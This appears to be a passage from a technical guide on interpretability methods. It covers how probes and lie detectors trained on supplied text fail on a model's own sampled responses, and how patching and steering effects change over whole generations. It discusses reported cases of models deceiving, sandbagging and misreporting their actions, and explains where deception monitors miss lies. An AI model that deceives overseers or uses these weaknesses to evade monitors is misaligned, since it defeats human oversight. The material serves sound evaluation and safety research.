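A small difference in fit can have a large effect on a finding. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), a follow-up to the work by Kissane and colleagues, compared two dictionaries for the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one trained on the Pile and one trained on chats. On chat data, the Pile dictionary explained 75% of the variance and the chat dictionary explained 81%. The researchers then tried to reconstruct the refusal direction, the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests.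 A single feature from the chat dictionary reconstructed it better than 32 features from the Pile dictionary. A researcher with only the Pile dictionary might have concluded that the model has no clear feature for refusal.

### Measuring the shift for a particular finding

G. and Lindsey studied older open models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and ran several of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B alone. They used simple prompts and didn't test agents, whose contexts alternate between their own text and material such as web pages or error messages. The comparisons of dictionary fit used models with at most 9 billion parameters. For a newer model or an agent, a researcher needs to measure the shift in activations directly and can do so in six steps.

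1. Choose prompts from the setting that the finding has to cover. For each prompt, sample two responses from the model under study, with the deployment settings, and one from another model of similar ability. Add the kind of supplied text that the original finding used. Match the topics, put every text in the same template with the same system prompt, and cut the texts to the same length. Length can be a strong clue to authorship. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* found that the chat model used it to identify its own text when the researchers let it vary.

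2. Replay all the texts under teacher forcing, and record the entropy, surprise and activations at every response token. Run the other model on both models' responses too, and calculate the own-text advantage as in the example with Models A and B. Estimate uncertainty by resampling whole prompts. For an agent, keep tokens it generated separate from tool output.

3. Compute the directions that the finding depends on separately for each kind of text, and compare them. The two sets of the model's own responses provide a baseline. If their directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.6, a similarity of 0.5 with the supplied text is little evidence of a shift. Repeat the comparison on tokens of similar type and surprise, to check that the bins don't differ for some other reason.

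4. If the finding uses a sparse autoencoder, compare the variance explained, the number of active features and the increase in loss on each kind of text. The loss increase is important because a small error in reconstruction can matter a great deal if it lies in a direction that affects the output.

5. Train a simple classifier to distinguish the model's own text from the other text using activations, and compare it with classifiers that use only the words. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) found that a linear boundary in activation space can separate human text from machine text, so success here is to be expected. *Represented but misread* (2026) offers a useful set of baselines for a similar test: short sequences of letters, words and word pairs, surface statistics such as sentence length, and the average of the input vectors before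 the network processes them. If these do as well as the activations, the classifier may only be detecting differences in wording.

6. Test whether the shift changes the finding. Suppose a linear probe gives each activation x the score w · x + b. If μ_own and μ_supplied are the average activations on the two kinds of text, the average score changes by:

   w · (μ_own − μ_supplied)

If w has length 1 and the averages are 10 units apart, the probe's average score changes by 0.1 when the cosine between w and the shift is 0.01, and by 5 when the cosine is 0.5. So a large shift can leave the average score almost unchanged, while a smaller shift along w can push most scores past the threshold. Measuring accuracy requires labeled responses, because the average score doesn't determine it. The next section covers how probes fail on such responses. Testing a claim about cause and effect requires repeating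 the intervention on the model's own text.

If a finding from web text fails on the model's own chat responses, the other model's responses to the same prompts help identify the cause. If the finding fails on those too, the chat setting is probably responsible, and existing chat logs may be good enough for correcting the method. If it fails only on the model's own responses, the researcher will need fresh samples from the model, and new ones whenever further training changes how it writes.

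## Testing probes and lie detectors on generated responses

Developers want to use probes to monitor models for problems such as deception. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. But a monitor has to work on responses that the model samples in deployment, and researchers often train probes on text from other sources.

To train a deception probe, a researcher collects answers labeled honest or deceptive and replays them through the model. At a chosen layer, the researcher records the activations at the response tokens, then usually averages them or keeps only the last one, which gives one vector x per answer. Logistic regression finds weights w and a bias b for the formula:

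P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

The fit pushes this probability toward 1 on the deceptive answers and toward 0 on the honest ones, without changing the language model. Finally, the researcher picks a threshold, and the monitor flags any response that scores above it.

The main difficulty is finding deceptive answers. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures that could lead them to misreport what they had done. The automatic judge found deception in only 7 of 405 runs by GPT-6 Astra and none of 472 by Claude Opus 5. It found two clear cases of equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem) across all nine models. To get enough examples of concealment and equivocation for training probes, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash write additional dialogues.

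### A probe that detects the wrong thing

Suppose a team writes 500 deceptive answers by hand and uses 500 ordinary answers sampled from the model as its honest examples. A probe could separate the two groups perfectly by detecting who wrote the text. Authorship is probably easy to detect, since even the directions for entropy and surprise seem to change between a model's own text and other text. The table shows how such a probe would classify 100 new answers of each kind.

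| Source | Actual label | Flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Deceptive | 100 |
| Sampled | Honest | 0 |
| Scripted | Honest | 100 |
| Sampled | Deceptive | 0 |

A test set split off from the training data contains only the first two kinds of answer, so the probe scores 100%. On all four kinds, it scores 50%. In deployment, where every response is sampled, the probe flags nothing. It misses every lie and raises no false alarms, so the operator may conclude that the model is honest. If the lies in the training data had been sampled and the honest answers scripted, the probe would flag every response in deployment.

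The team can remove this shortcut by also writing honest answers by hand, so that authorship no longer predicts the label. But the probe may still fail on sampled answers if human-written lies differ from the model's.

### Edited and sampled hallucinations

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023), an early study of hallucinations, found this kind of failure. The researchers had Llama 2 13B summarize news articles, answer in a conversation using a given fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. Annotators marked any words that the source material didn't support. The researchers also used artificial hallucinations based on human-written reference answers. For the summaries, these came from an existing dataset in which people had edited the summaries to introduce errors. For the other two tasks, the researchers changed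 the source material so that the original answer no longer matched it.

They trained probes on each kind of hallucination and tested both on sampled responses. The scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hallucinations with the share of hallucinations that the probe flags. The last column shows the score of a detector that flags responses at random, at the rate that gives the best F1.

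| Task | Trained on edited examples | Trained on sampled examples | Random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The 0.83 has to be compared with the last column, because a detector that flags everything can also have a high F1. If a share p of responses contain hallucinations, that detector's F1 is 2p / (1 + p). In the conversation task, 70% of the sampled responses contained a hallucination, so flagging everything would score about 0.82. The probe trained on edited examples had therefore learned little that was useful for that task, and for restaurants it did no better than chance.

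Testing on more edited examples would have hidden this, because the same probes scored 0.86, 0.95 and 0.99 on those, with the highest score on restaurants.

The probes can't have used authorship as a shortcut here, because the faithful answers in the edited data were also human-written. CH-Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that artificial errors differ from the ones models make, and suggest that the activations differ too. The comparison is weakest for the summaries, which had fewer edited examples than sampled ones and different annotation instructions. For the other two tasks, the researchers matched the training set sizes.

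Probes trained on the activations of Llama 2 7B and 70B, which had only read the 13B model's responses, detected hallucinations about equally well. This suggests that the probes detect a mismatch between the response and its source, which a model can work out by reading. Training probes on supplied text may be less of a problem for properties like this. For instance, a talk at a workshop on actionable interpretability reported that probes trained on synthetic data to detect conversations in which serious harm is possible also did well on real data. Deception may be harder to detect, because it depends on what the model believes as well as on the text.

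### Training on the same words under two instructions

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) avoids differences in wording by placing the same factual statement in the model's turn after two different instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learned to distinguish the two instructions, and all the training responses were supplied to the model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes a further precaution, leaving out the last five tokens of each response. The probe then receives activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the statement true or false.

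Researchers usually score such probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe scored above 0.96 in tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

They then applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and tested the resulting detector on responses sampled from that model in ten deception datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689. It reached 0.984 in a game where the model had explicit instructions to lie, but was only 0.518 for sandbagging. On one set of questions about known facts, it was 0.374, so honest answers tended to score higher than lies.

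The drop may not be due to training the probe on supplied text. The original probe was for a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and some of the datasets were different. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) also used Llama 3.3 70B when reproducing the probe. The activations did contain enough information to separate the responses. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 80% of the sampled responses in a dataset and tested them on the rest, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, though some of that success may come from features peculiar to each dataset.

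The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. A single pair of instructions selected on a small validation set raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797, an optimistic figure because an operator couldn't choose this way in deployment. The original instructions led to false alarms on fiction and on a truthful answer about aircraft software from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson.

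The usual way of training probes may put too much weight on surface features. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) restricted probes on Llama 3.1 8B to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. With the right components, the probes did nearly as well on new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. To choose components without knowing which were right, the researchers had a language model judge which ones seemed to represent deception in general. This closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging.

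### Crossing the source of the training text with the source of the test text

Researchers at the AI safety organization FAR.AI compared supplied and sampled lies more directly in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026). They used probes to decide which responses an expensive, reliable labeler should check when preparing training data. The supplied responses came from people or other companies' models. The researchers elicited the sampled ones, both truthful and deceptive, from the Llama model under study. They set each probe's threshold to catch a fixed share of the lies, so a worse probe produces more false positives (honest responses that it flags).

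| Probe trained on | Responses to judge | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | Supplied | The lowest for both the 8B and 70B models |
| Supplied | Model's own | The highest, and over half of honest responses for the 8B model when the probe had to catch nearly all lies |
| Model's own | Supplied | Nearly as high as in the row above for the 70B model |
| Model's own | Model's own | For the 70B model, about as low as in the first row until the probe had to catch more than 90% of lies |

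The first two rows use the same probe, so the increase must come from the responses it judged. The researchers conclude that a detector for the model's own responses should be trained on the model's own responses. The first and last rows are harder to compare because the researchers also scaled the activations and chose the regularization (which limits overfitting) differently for the two probes. The supplied responses were also shorter and cleaner, which may have made lies easier to detect.

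Most of the model's "own" lies weren't strictly on-policy. The model rarely lied without encouragement, so for over 70% of the deceptive responses the researchers added an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response". They removed the instruction after generating the lie, which made the lie off-policy text. The table shows that matching the model's style helps, but lies the model tells without an instruction could still differ from these.

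Changing a probe's training dataset can hurt its performance as much as changing the author of the responses. In FAR.AI's summary of the work, a probe for Llama 70B that was trained and tested on the same dataset caught 90% of lies and wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest responses. That false positive rate was 3.7% with training data from MASK, a benchmark of lies under pressure, and 14% with simple true and false statements. For Qwen 32B, switching to MASK raised the rate from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%.

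### Whether sampled lies are enough

If foreign text were the main reason that lie detectors generalize poorly, training on sampled lies should largely solve the problem. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), published by Anthropic. They built 12 settings that lead models to lie and collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families. Typically, they asked a question neutrally to establish what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure, such as in a role that required protecting a company's reputation. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a candidate lie, and GPT-5 decided whether to label it a lie.

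Their detectors were Gemma 3 models rather than probes, fine-tuned to read a transcript and answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They used half of the lie types for training and the other half for testing. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 before fine-tuning to 0.95 after. On new types it was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither more training nor a wider mix of lie types closed the gap.

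The detectors transferred best between similar-looking settings. A detector trained on cases where a model denied being able to work with ASCII text also detected models that pretended to be bad at chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay. Hopkins and colleagues suggest the detectors learned the surface form of each setting.

Labeling is a serious difficulty in this work. The GPT-5 review changed about a quarter of the original labels, and the researchers say they don't fully trust even the final ones. If 10% of the labels in a balanced test set are wrong at random, even a detector that ranks every response correctly gets an AUROC of only 0.90. Random errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the same labeling process allowed scores of 0.95 on familiar types. Consistent errors could explain more. For example, if a model takes on different beliefs when it plays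 a role, some responses labeled as lies aren't lies, and the detector may have learned to recognize a change of role.

The experiment shows that sampled lies aren't enough for good generalization. They may still be better than supplied lies, but the experiment can't show whether they are, because the researchers didn't train a matching detector on supplied lies alone. It also leaves open how a probe would perform on the same data. FAR.AI's 2-by-2 comparison suggests that matching the source of the text still matters even when the kind of lie stays the same.

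### Long contexts

A probe can also fail when only the text's length changes and the kind of author stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes monitor users' prompts, which are supplied text in deployment too. The probes were trained on short prompts, then tested on attacks hidden among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. A probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks, and one that learned how much weight to give each token missed 88%.

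Averaging fails in long prompts because the harmless tokens far outnumber the harmful ones. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 4 each and all others score −1. In a 200-token prompt the average is 1.5, but in a 100,000-token prompt it is about −1, nearly the same as for a harmless prompt. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks, although it too was trained only on short prompts.

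Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, since every additional window adds another chance of a false alarm. If each window had a one-in-a-million chance and the windows were independent, a harmless prompt with 900,000 of them would trigger an alarm 59% of the time. One probe that used the highest-scoring tokens flagged 1.9% of ordinary short prompts and 44% of harmless long ones. For the selected design, the rates were 0.7% and 1.2%. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. The same problem can affect any probe trained on short answers and then used on long reasoning or an agent's whole transcript.

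### What a high AUROC can hide

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks all responses, but a monitor's usefulness depends on the few with the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to detect false claims in agents' reports. They replayed transcripts from Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. The AUROC was 0.979, but at a 1% false-positive rate the probe caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs. It caught 56.8% at a 2% rate and all of them at 5%.

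The 18.9% is 7 of only 37 deceptive runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 34%. The false-positive rates are also per turn, while the shares caught are per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of honest 16-turn runs would have at least one. At 5% per turn, 56% would.

Even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm reviewers with false alarms if deceptive responses are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, and a probe catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones, so only 8% of the flagged responses are deceptive. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, 47% of the flagged responses would be deceptive.

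### Testing a probe before deployment

The test set should consist of responses that the model sampled in the deployment setup, including honest and deceptive ones from similar prompts. The evaluator should set these aside before training and keep all responses to the same prompt in the same split. If lies are too rare, the evaluator can elicit more with incentives or pressure that stay in the context during the replay. Lies that needed an explicit instruction should be scored separately, because they may be unusually easy to detect. People should check a sample of the labels against evidence such as tool logs.

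The evaluator next tests the probe on both supplied and sampled responses, first for the kinds of deception it was trained on and then for kinds left out of training. Each of these four groups needs honest and deceptive examples from the same source, or the probe can succeed by detecting who or what wrote the text. If the score drops on sampled responses with familiar kinds of deception, the obvious remedy is to train the probe on sampled text. If it drops mainly on new kinds, more samples of the old kinds probably won't help, and the developer should either train on the new kinds or limit the claim to the kinds already tested.

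A few real examples can still be useful for training. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) found that with ten or fewer positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than keeping the classes balanced. Adding positives generated by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but too many generated positives made the probe worse. This added text should all stay out of the test set.

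Evaluators should set the threshold on real traffic, because curated honest examples rarely cover everything users ask for. Kramár and colleagues included anonymized traffic in their benign data and gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much weight as missed attacks. The probe they selected raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions, about ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts. Evaluators of a deception probe could likewise measure false alarms on fiction, roleplay and honest mistakes. Real traffic may contain a few lies, so someone should read the highest-scoring responses before counting them as false alarms.

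The evaluator should then fix the threshold and measure the share of lies caught and the false-positive rate on new data. Both should be reported for the unit that reviewers will handle, such as a response or a whole run. With 10,000 honest responses, the evaluator can measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. The number of deceptive examples matters just as much, and usually limits precision more.

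Finally, a test should compare the probe with a language model that reads the same transcript. In Hopkins and colleagues' tests, the large model Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no fine-tuning. A probe may still be worth using because it takes less compute, and it can be combined with a language model. Kramár and colleagues got a lower error rate by using a probe and sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash than by using either method alone, although the uncertainty was large.

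## Testing circuits and steering over whole responses

A probe reads activations without changing them, so it can't show what causes a behavior. To find causes, researchers change the activations and compare the model's output with and without the change. They often check only the next token after a fixed prompt, but an effect on one token can grow, fade or disappear over a whole response.

### How activation patching works

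Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains interpretability methods to non-experts, gives an example with two prompts and three passes through the model.

1. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and saves the activations.
2. The researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome".
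3. The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one.

If the prediction moves toward "Paris", the copied activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The researcher repeats this for other layers, positions and components, and the components with large effects are candidates for a circuit.

The usual measure is the difference between the two answers' raw scores, or logits:

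logit difference = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome) = ln [ P(Paris) / P(Rome) ]

Suppose the logit difference is +3 for the Eiffel Tower prompt, −5 for the Colosseum prompt, and +1 for the Colosseum prompt with the patch. The patch then closes 6 of the 8 points between the prompts, or 75%. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), this measure is unaffected by components that raise both answers' logits equally, and it captures partial effects that don't change the top token.

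The logit difference also leaves out every token except the two being compared. A difference of +3 makes "Paris" about 20 times as likely as "Rome", but the probabilities could be 80% and 4% or 0.8% and 0.04%. In the second case, the model would almost always generate some other token. The choice of measure can change which activations seem important. In tests on GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of a fact's subject stood out more when the researchers measured probability rather than logit difference.

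### What a circuit leaves open

A circuit found this way helps cause one prediction on the tested prompts. This result holds exactly for the first token the model generates after those prompts. It doesn't show whether the circuit still operates 50 tokens later, or whether the final answer depends on it.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, found a circuit that stopped mattering once the model could write out its reasoning. They showed Gemma 4 26B two example pictures with a made-up label and asked which of two new pictures, A or B, the label also fit. One new picture had the same pattern of sizes and colors as the examples, while the other reused the examples' objects in a different pattern. They patched each attention head, a component that moves information between positions, and measured the change in the logit difference between "A" and "B". They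 then switched off the heads that most strongly pushed the answer toward the picture with the matching pattern.

| Heads switched off | Matching pattern chosen, direct answer | Matching pattern chosen, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest | 86.7% | 100% |
| The three strongest | 50%, as expected from guessing | 100% |

The model needed the three heads to answer directly but not to answer after reasoning. The written reasoning may have stated the pattern in words, which the model could then use without those heads, but Minegishi and colleagues do not determine the mechanism. Each percentage comes from 60 judgments, so the test could have missed a small effect of the heads on reasoned answers.

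The same heads did matter in another task with long outputs, ARC-AGI-1, where the model had to solve puzzles by generating whole grids of colored cells. When the model was not prompted to think step by step, switching off the three heads reduced the share of correct cells more than switching off three random heads did. A circuit's importance can therefore depend on both the task and what the model writes before its answer.

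### Effects at fixed tokens and through changed tokens

An intervention can affect a response in two ways. It can change the model's predictions while the tokens stay the same, or it can change an early token, which then affects everything after it. The notation from the first section separates the two. If f′ and M′ are the measurement and the distribution of prefixes under the intervention, then:

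total change = Σ M′(h) · f′(h) − Σ M(h) · f(h)

= Σ M(h) · [f′(h) − f(h)] + Σ [M′(h) − M(h)] · f′(h)

The left sum in the last line is the fixed-token effect, which a researcher can measure by replaying the model's ordinary responses with the intervention on. The right sum is the through-token effect, which appears only when the model generates new text.

Suppose an intervention acts only on the first token of a response and raises the chance of an opening that signals refusal, such as "Sorry", from 0.2 to 0.5. The effect on the rate of full refusals depends on how strongly the first token determines the rest of the response.

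| Full refusal after a refusing start | Full refusal after another start | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.236 | 0.515 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The rise is 0.3 × (0.98 − 0.05) in the top row and 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.4) in the bottom row. A study that measured only the first token would find the same result for both models.

The fixed-token effect can also reach later positions, because a patch at one position changes the vectors that later tokens draw on, even if the words stay the same. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) isolates this effect by giving every run the same six-token continuation. The model samples nothing, so a patch can affect later predictions only through activations.

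### When a changed probability changes the text

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) measured both next-token probabilities and generated text. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token to 8 of 128 experts in every layer. They added a constant to the score of one chosen expert per layer, which let them steer a token toward experts that the model normally uses for something else.

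One experiment steered the colon that introduces a type in Python code toward the experts for the colon in clock times. The model then wrote strings of digits instead of types. Digits made up 79% of the output, compared with 9% without steering and 2% with randomly chosen experts.

Steering toward a topic had much less effect on the text. With the experts for money, the probability of money words was 3.6 times as high as with random experts, but only about 1% of the generated words were about money, no more than with random experts.

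To explain the difference, Athmaram and colleagues steered only some of the 12 generated tokens in the digit experiment:

| Tokens steered | Share of digits in the output |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5% |
| The first | 21% |
| The first four | 60% |
| All after the fourth | 41% |
| All | 79% |

Four tokens are a third of the output, so many of the later, unsteered tokens must also have been digits. Athmaram and colleagues conclude that digits make further digits more likely, which is a through-token effect. Part of the increase could instead have come from the altered activations at the steered positions, since the model could still attend to them when generating later tokens. Generating the rest of the output from the same digits, with all activations recomputed without steering, would separate these explanations.

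They also suggest that topic words don't reinforce themselves in this way, but didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that topic words remained rare. Steering toward religion raised the probability of religious words about sevenfold, but only to 0.8%. At that rate, about one in six 20-token continuations would contain a religious word. The steering was also unusually strong. It gave the chosen expert about 96% of the weight in its layer, whereas the top-ranked expert normally gets about 42%.

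### Following a mechanism through a response

Many behaviors, such as writing in verse, have no single token that a researcher can measure. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, patch one attention head at a time and score whole responses. For example, they take a prompt asking for prose about time, patch in a head's activations from the matching prompt for verse, and compute:

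effect of the head = ln P(verse response) − ln P(prose response)

The model generated both responses, each after its own prompt. Because the method scores them as supplied text, it measures a fixed-token effect. A few tokens, such as the first line break in a poem, could account for most of this effect, so researchers should also check it token by token.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues then steered the highest-ranked heads during free generation and had another language model judge whether each response showed the intended behavior, stayed on topic and was fluent. Across three tasks and three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, steering these heads worked better than steering heads chosen with linear probes. Scores on supplied responses can therefore help researchers decide where to intervene, even though they don't show how much the generated text will change.

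*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) proposes another method for open-ended output. The method looks for the components needed to recover the model's own response, using a run with padding tokens as the baseline.

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) patched a model during free generation instead. Akarlar sampled Qwen 2.5 1.5B 20 times on each of 61 prompts, and 27 of the prompts produced both correct and hallucinated answers. Akarlar then copied one layer's activation from a correct run into a hallucinated run, soon after the two diverged, and let the model continue. At the best layer, this produced a correct answer in 33% of trials. The reverse patch produced a hallucination in up to 87.5% of trials.

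Akarlar concludes that a model can easily start hallucinating but has difficulty stopping. This is doubtful because only 10.4% of the answers were correct when Akarlar sampled the prompts again without a patch. That is the right baseline for corrections, but the 87.5% should be compared with the rate of hallucinations in new samples. If that rate is also high, a patch that merely disrupts a correct run could produce the same result.

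Patching four successive steps corrected 33.3% of hallucinated runs, compared with 12.5% for patching one step. But each figure comes from 24 trials, and the same single-step patch corrected 29.2% and 33.3% in other tests in the paper, so the benefit of patching more steps could be noise.

### Steering scores from multiple choice

Contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, starts with questions that have two answer options, one of which shows the target behavior. The researcher averages the difference between the two options' activations to get a vector v. During generation, the software replaces an activation x with x + αv, where α sets the strength and direction.

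In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this method on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They measured how the logit difference between the answer letters changed with α. For several datasets, steering shifted this difference in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. The effect also often depended on whether the target answer was A or B, even though they had balanced the letters when computing the vector. They didn't score written answers because earlier work had found that multiple-choice results generally agreed with written ones. Some of the effects they measured may therefore be specific to answer letters.

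Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, give an example where the two formats give different results. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat to accept changes to itself and asked whether it would authorize a more formal tone. With two options to choose from, it authorized the change. Without them, its response was that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorization.

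Pres and colleagues wanted to measure such effects on a larger scale, with an evaluation closer to open-ended use. They compared the likelihoods of continuations that GPT-4 had written for 50 prompts, some showing the target behavior and some the opposite. On the hardest quarter of the examples, steering the model toward accepting changes lowered the average log-likelihood of both kinds, by 0.01 for the target behavior and 0.04 for the opposite. This evaluation covers full sentences, but it uses teacher forcing on another model's text, so it leaves out any effect that steering has through the tokens the steered model itself generates.

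*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tests the same steering vectors on multiple-choice questions and on freely generated answers. Raj used multiple-choice questions to choose the steering layers and strengths for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then fixed these settings. Across seven behaviors, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points on new questions, almost the same as on the questions used for selection. For three of the behaviors, Raj also had each model answer 24 open-ended prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how strongly each answer showed the behavior, from 0 to 4, without being told which model or steering setting had produced it.

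| Behavior | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. It could reduce refusal but not increase it, and steering in either direction increased hallucination. Raj didn't check the judge's ratings against human ones, and the open-ended prompts differ from the multiple-choice questions in more than format. Even so, the multiple-choice gains didn't predict all of these results.

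In free generation, some steered answers also didn't finish within the 4,096-token limit. This happened with Llama 3.1 8B on 7 of 24 prompts when it was steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when it was steered toward hallucination. Raj removed these prompts from that model's ratings, so the table doesn't include the failures.

Steering can work well in open-ended text. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) found that it could control the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. Steering may also fail because the direction was poorly chosen. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labeled data to choose better autoencoder features and came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights.

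### Causal tracing doesn't predict where edits work

Finding where a model carries a fact doesn't necessarily show where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher adds noise to the input vectors for a fact's subject, then restores activations from the normal run to see which ones bring back the right answer. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A layer has a large tracing effect if restoring its activations recovers much of the lost probability.

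ROME, the editing method described earlier, edits a layer chosen from average tracing results. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing also predicted editing success for individual facts. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they edited one layer at a time and measured how much the edit raised the probability of a new, false answer. At ROME's usual layer, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

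With ROME, average success was above 96% at every tested layer but the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained at most another 3.2% of the variation with other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and in attempts to erase or strengthen a fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model adds at other layers.

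The experiments used short factual prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters. They also measured success by a probability after a fixed prompt, and edits that pass such tests often fail in free generation. A researcher who plans to edit or steer a model should therefore try several locations, including ones where patching found little effect, and compare the text the model generates after each change.

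### Testing an intervention over whole responses

1. Generate responses in the deployment setup without the intervention. Choose several positions in each, such as the first token, the 20th, the 100th and the one just before the final answer. Apply the intervention at each position and measure its effect on the next token. Patching also needs a second response to copy from, so use one from a closely matched prompt and check that the two positions have the same role.

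2. Replay the responses with their tokens fixed and the intervention active wherever it would be in deployment. Record how much each next-token distribution changes, for example by KL divergence. If the behavior has no single token, compare the likelihoods of whole responses that do and don't show it.

3. Generate new responses with the intervention, with several samples per prompt, and grade them. Greedy decoding can hide an effect. When Pres and colleagues steered a model toward short-term choices, it still chose to wait for a better car, but "latter" (waiting) and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39. Include random vectors of the same size as a control. In Raj's multiple-choice tests, these had almost no effect on average.

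4. Swap the openings to separate the two kinds of effect. Take the first 20 tokens of responses generated with and without the intervention, recompute their activations normally, and continue each opening both ways. These invented refusal rates show how to interpret the results:

| Opening | Rest generated normally | Rest generated with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Generated normally | 24% | 36% |
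| Generated with the intervention | 46% | 52% |

The changed opening alone raises refusal by 22 points, and intervening only after the opening raises it by 12. Together they raise it by 28 points, less than the sum of 34, so the effects overlap. If the refusal rate differs when the intervention runs without interruption, the difference comes from altered activations that the restart removed.

5. Measure side effects on the same responses and on unrelated tasks. *Where to Steer* (2026) had GPT-5.5 rate fluency, repetition and coherence from 1 to 5, and found no substantial differences between steered and unsteered text. Count answers that never end as failures. Include tasks with written solutions too, because multiple-choice tests can miss damage. Raj chose steering strengths that kept estimated losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within 3 percentage points, but accuracy on written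 math problems fell by an average of 10 points. Each math test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases.

If a probe grades the output, the text should first be run through the model again without the intervention, because the steering vector could otherwise raise the probe's score directly, even if the text hadn't changed. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) does this for verb tense.

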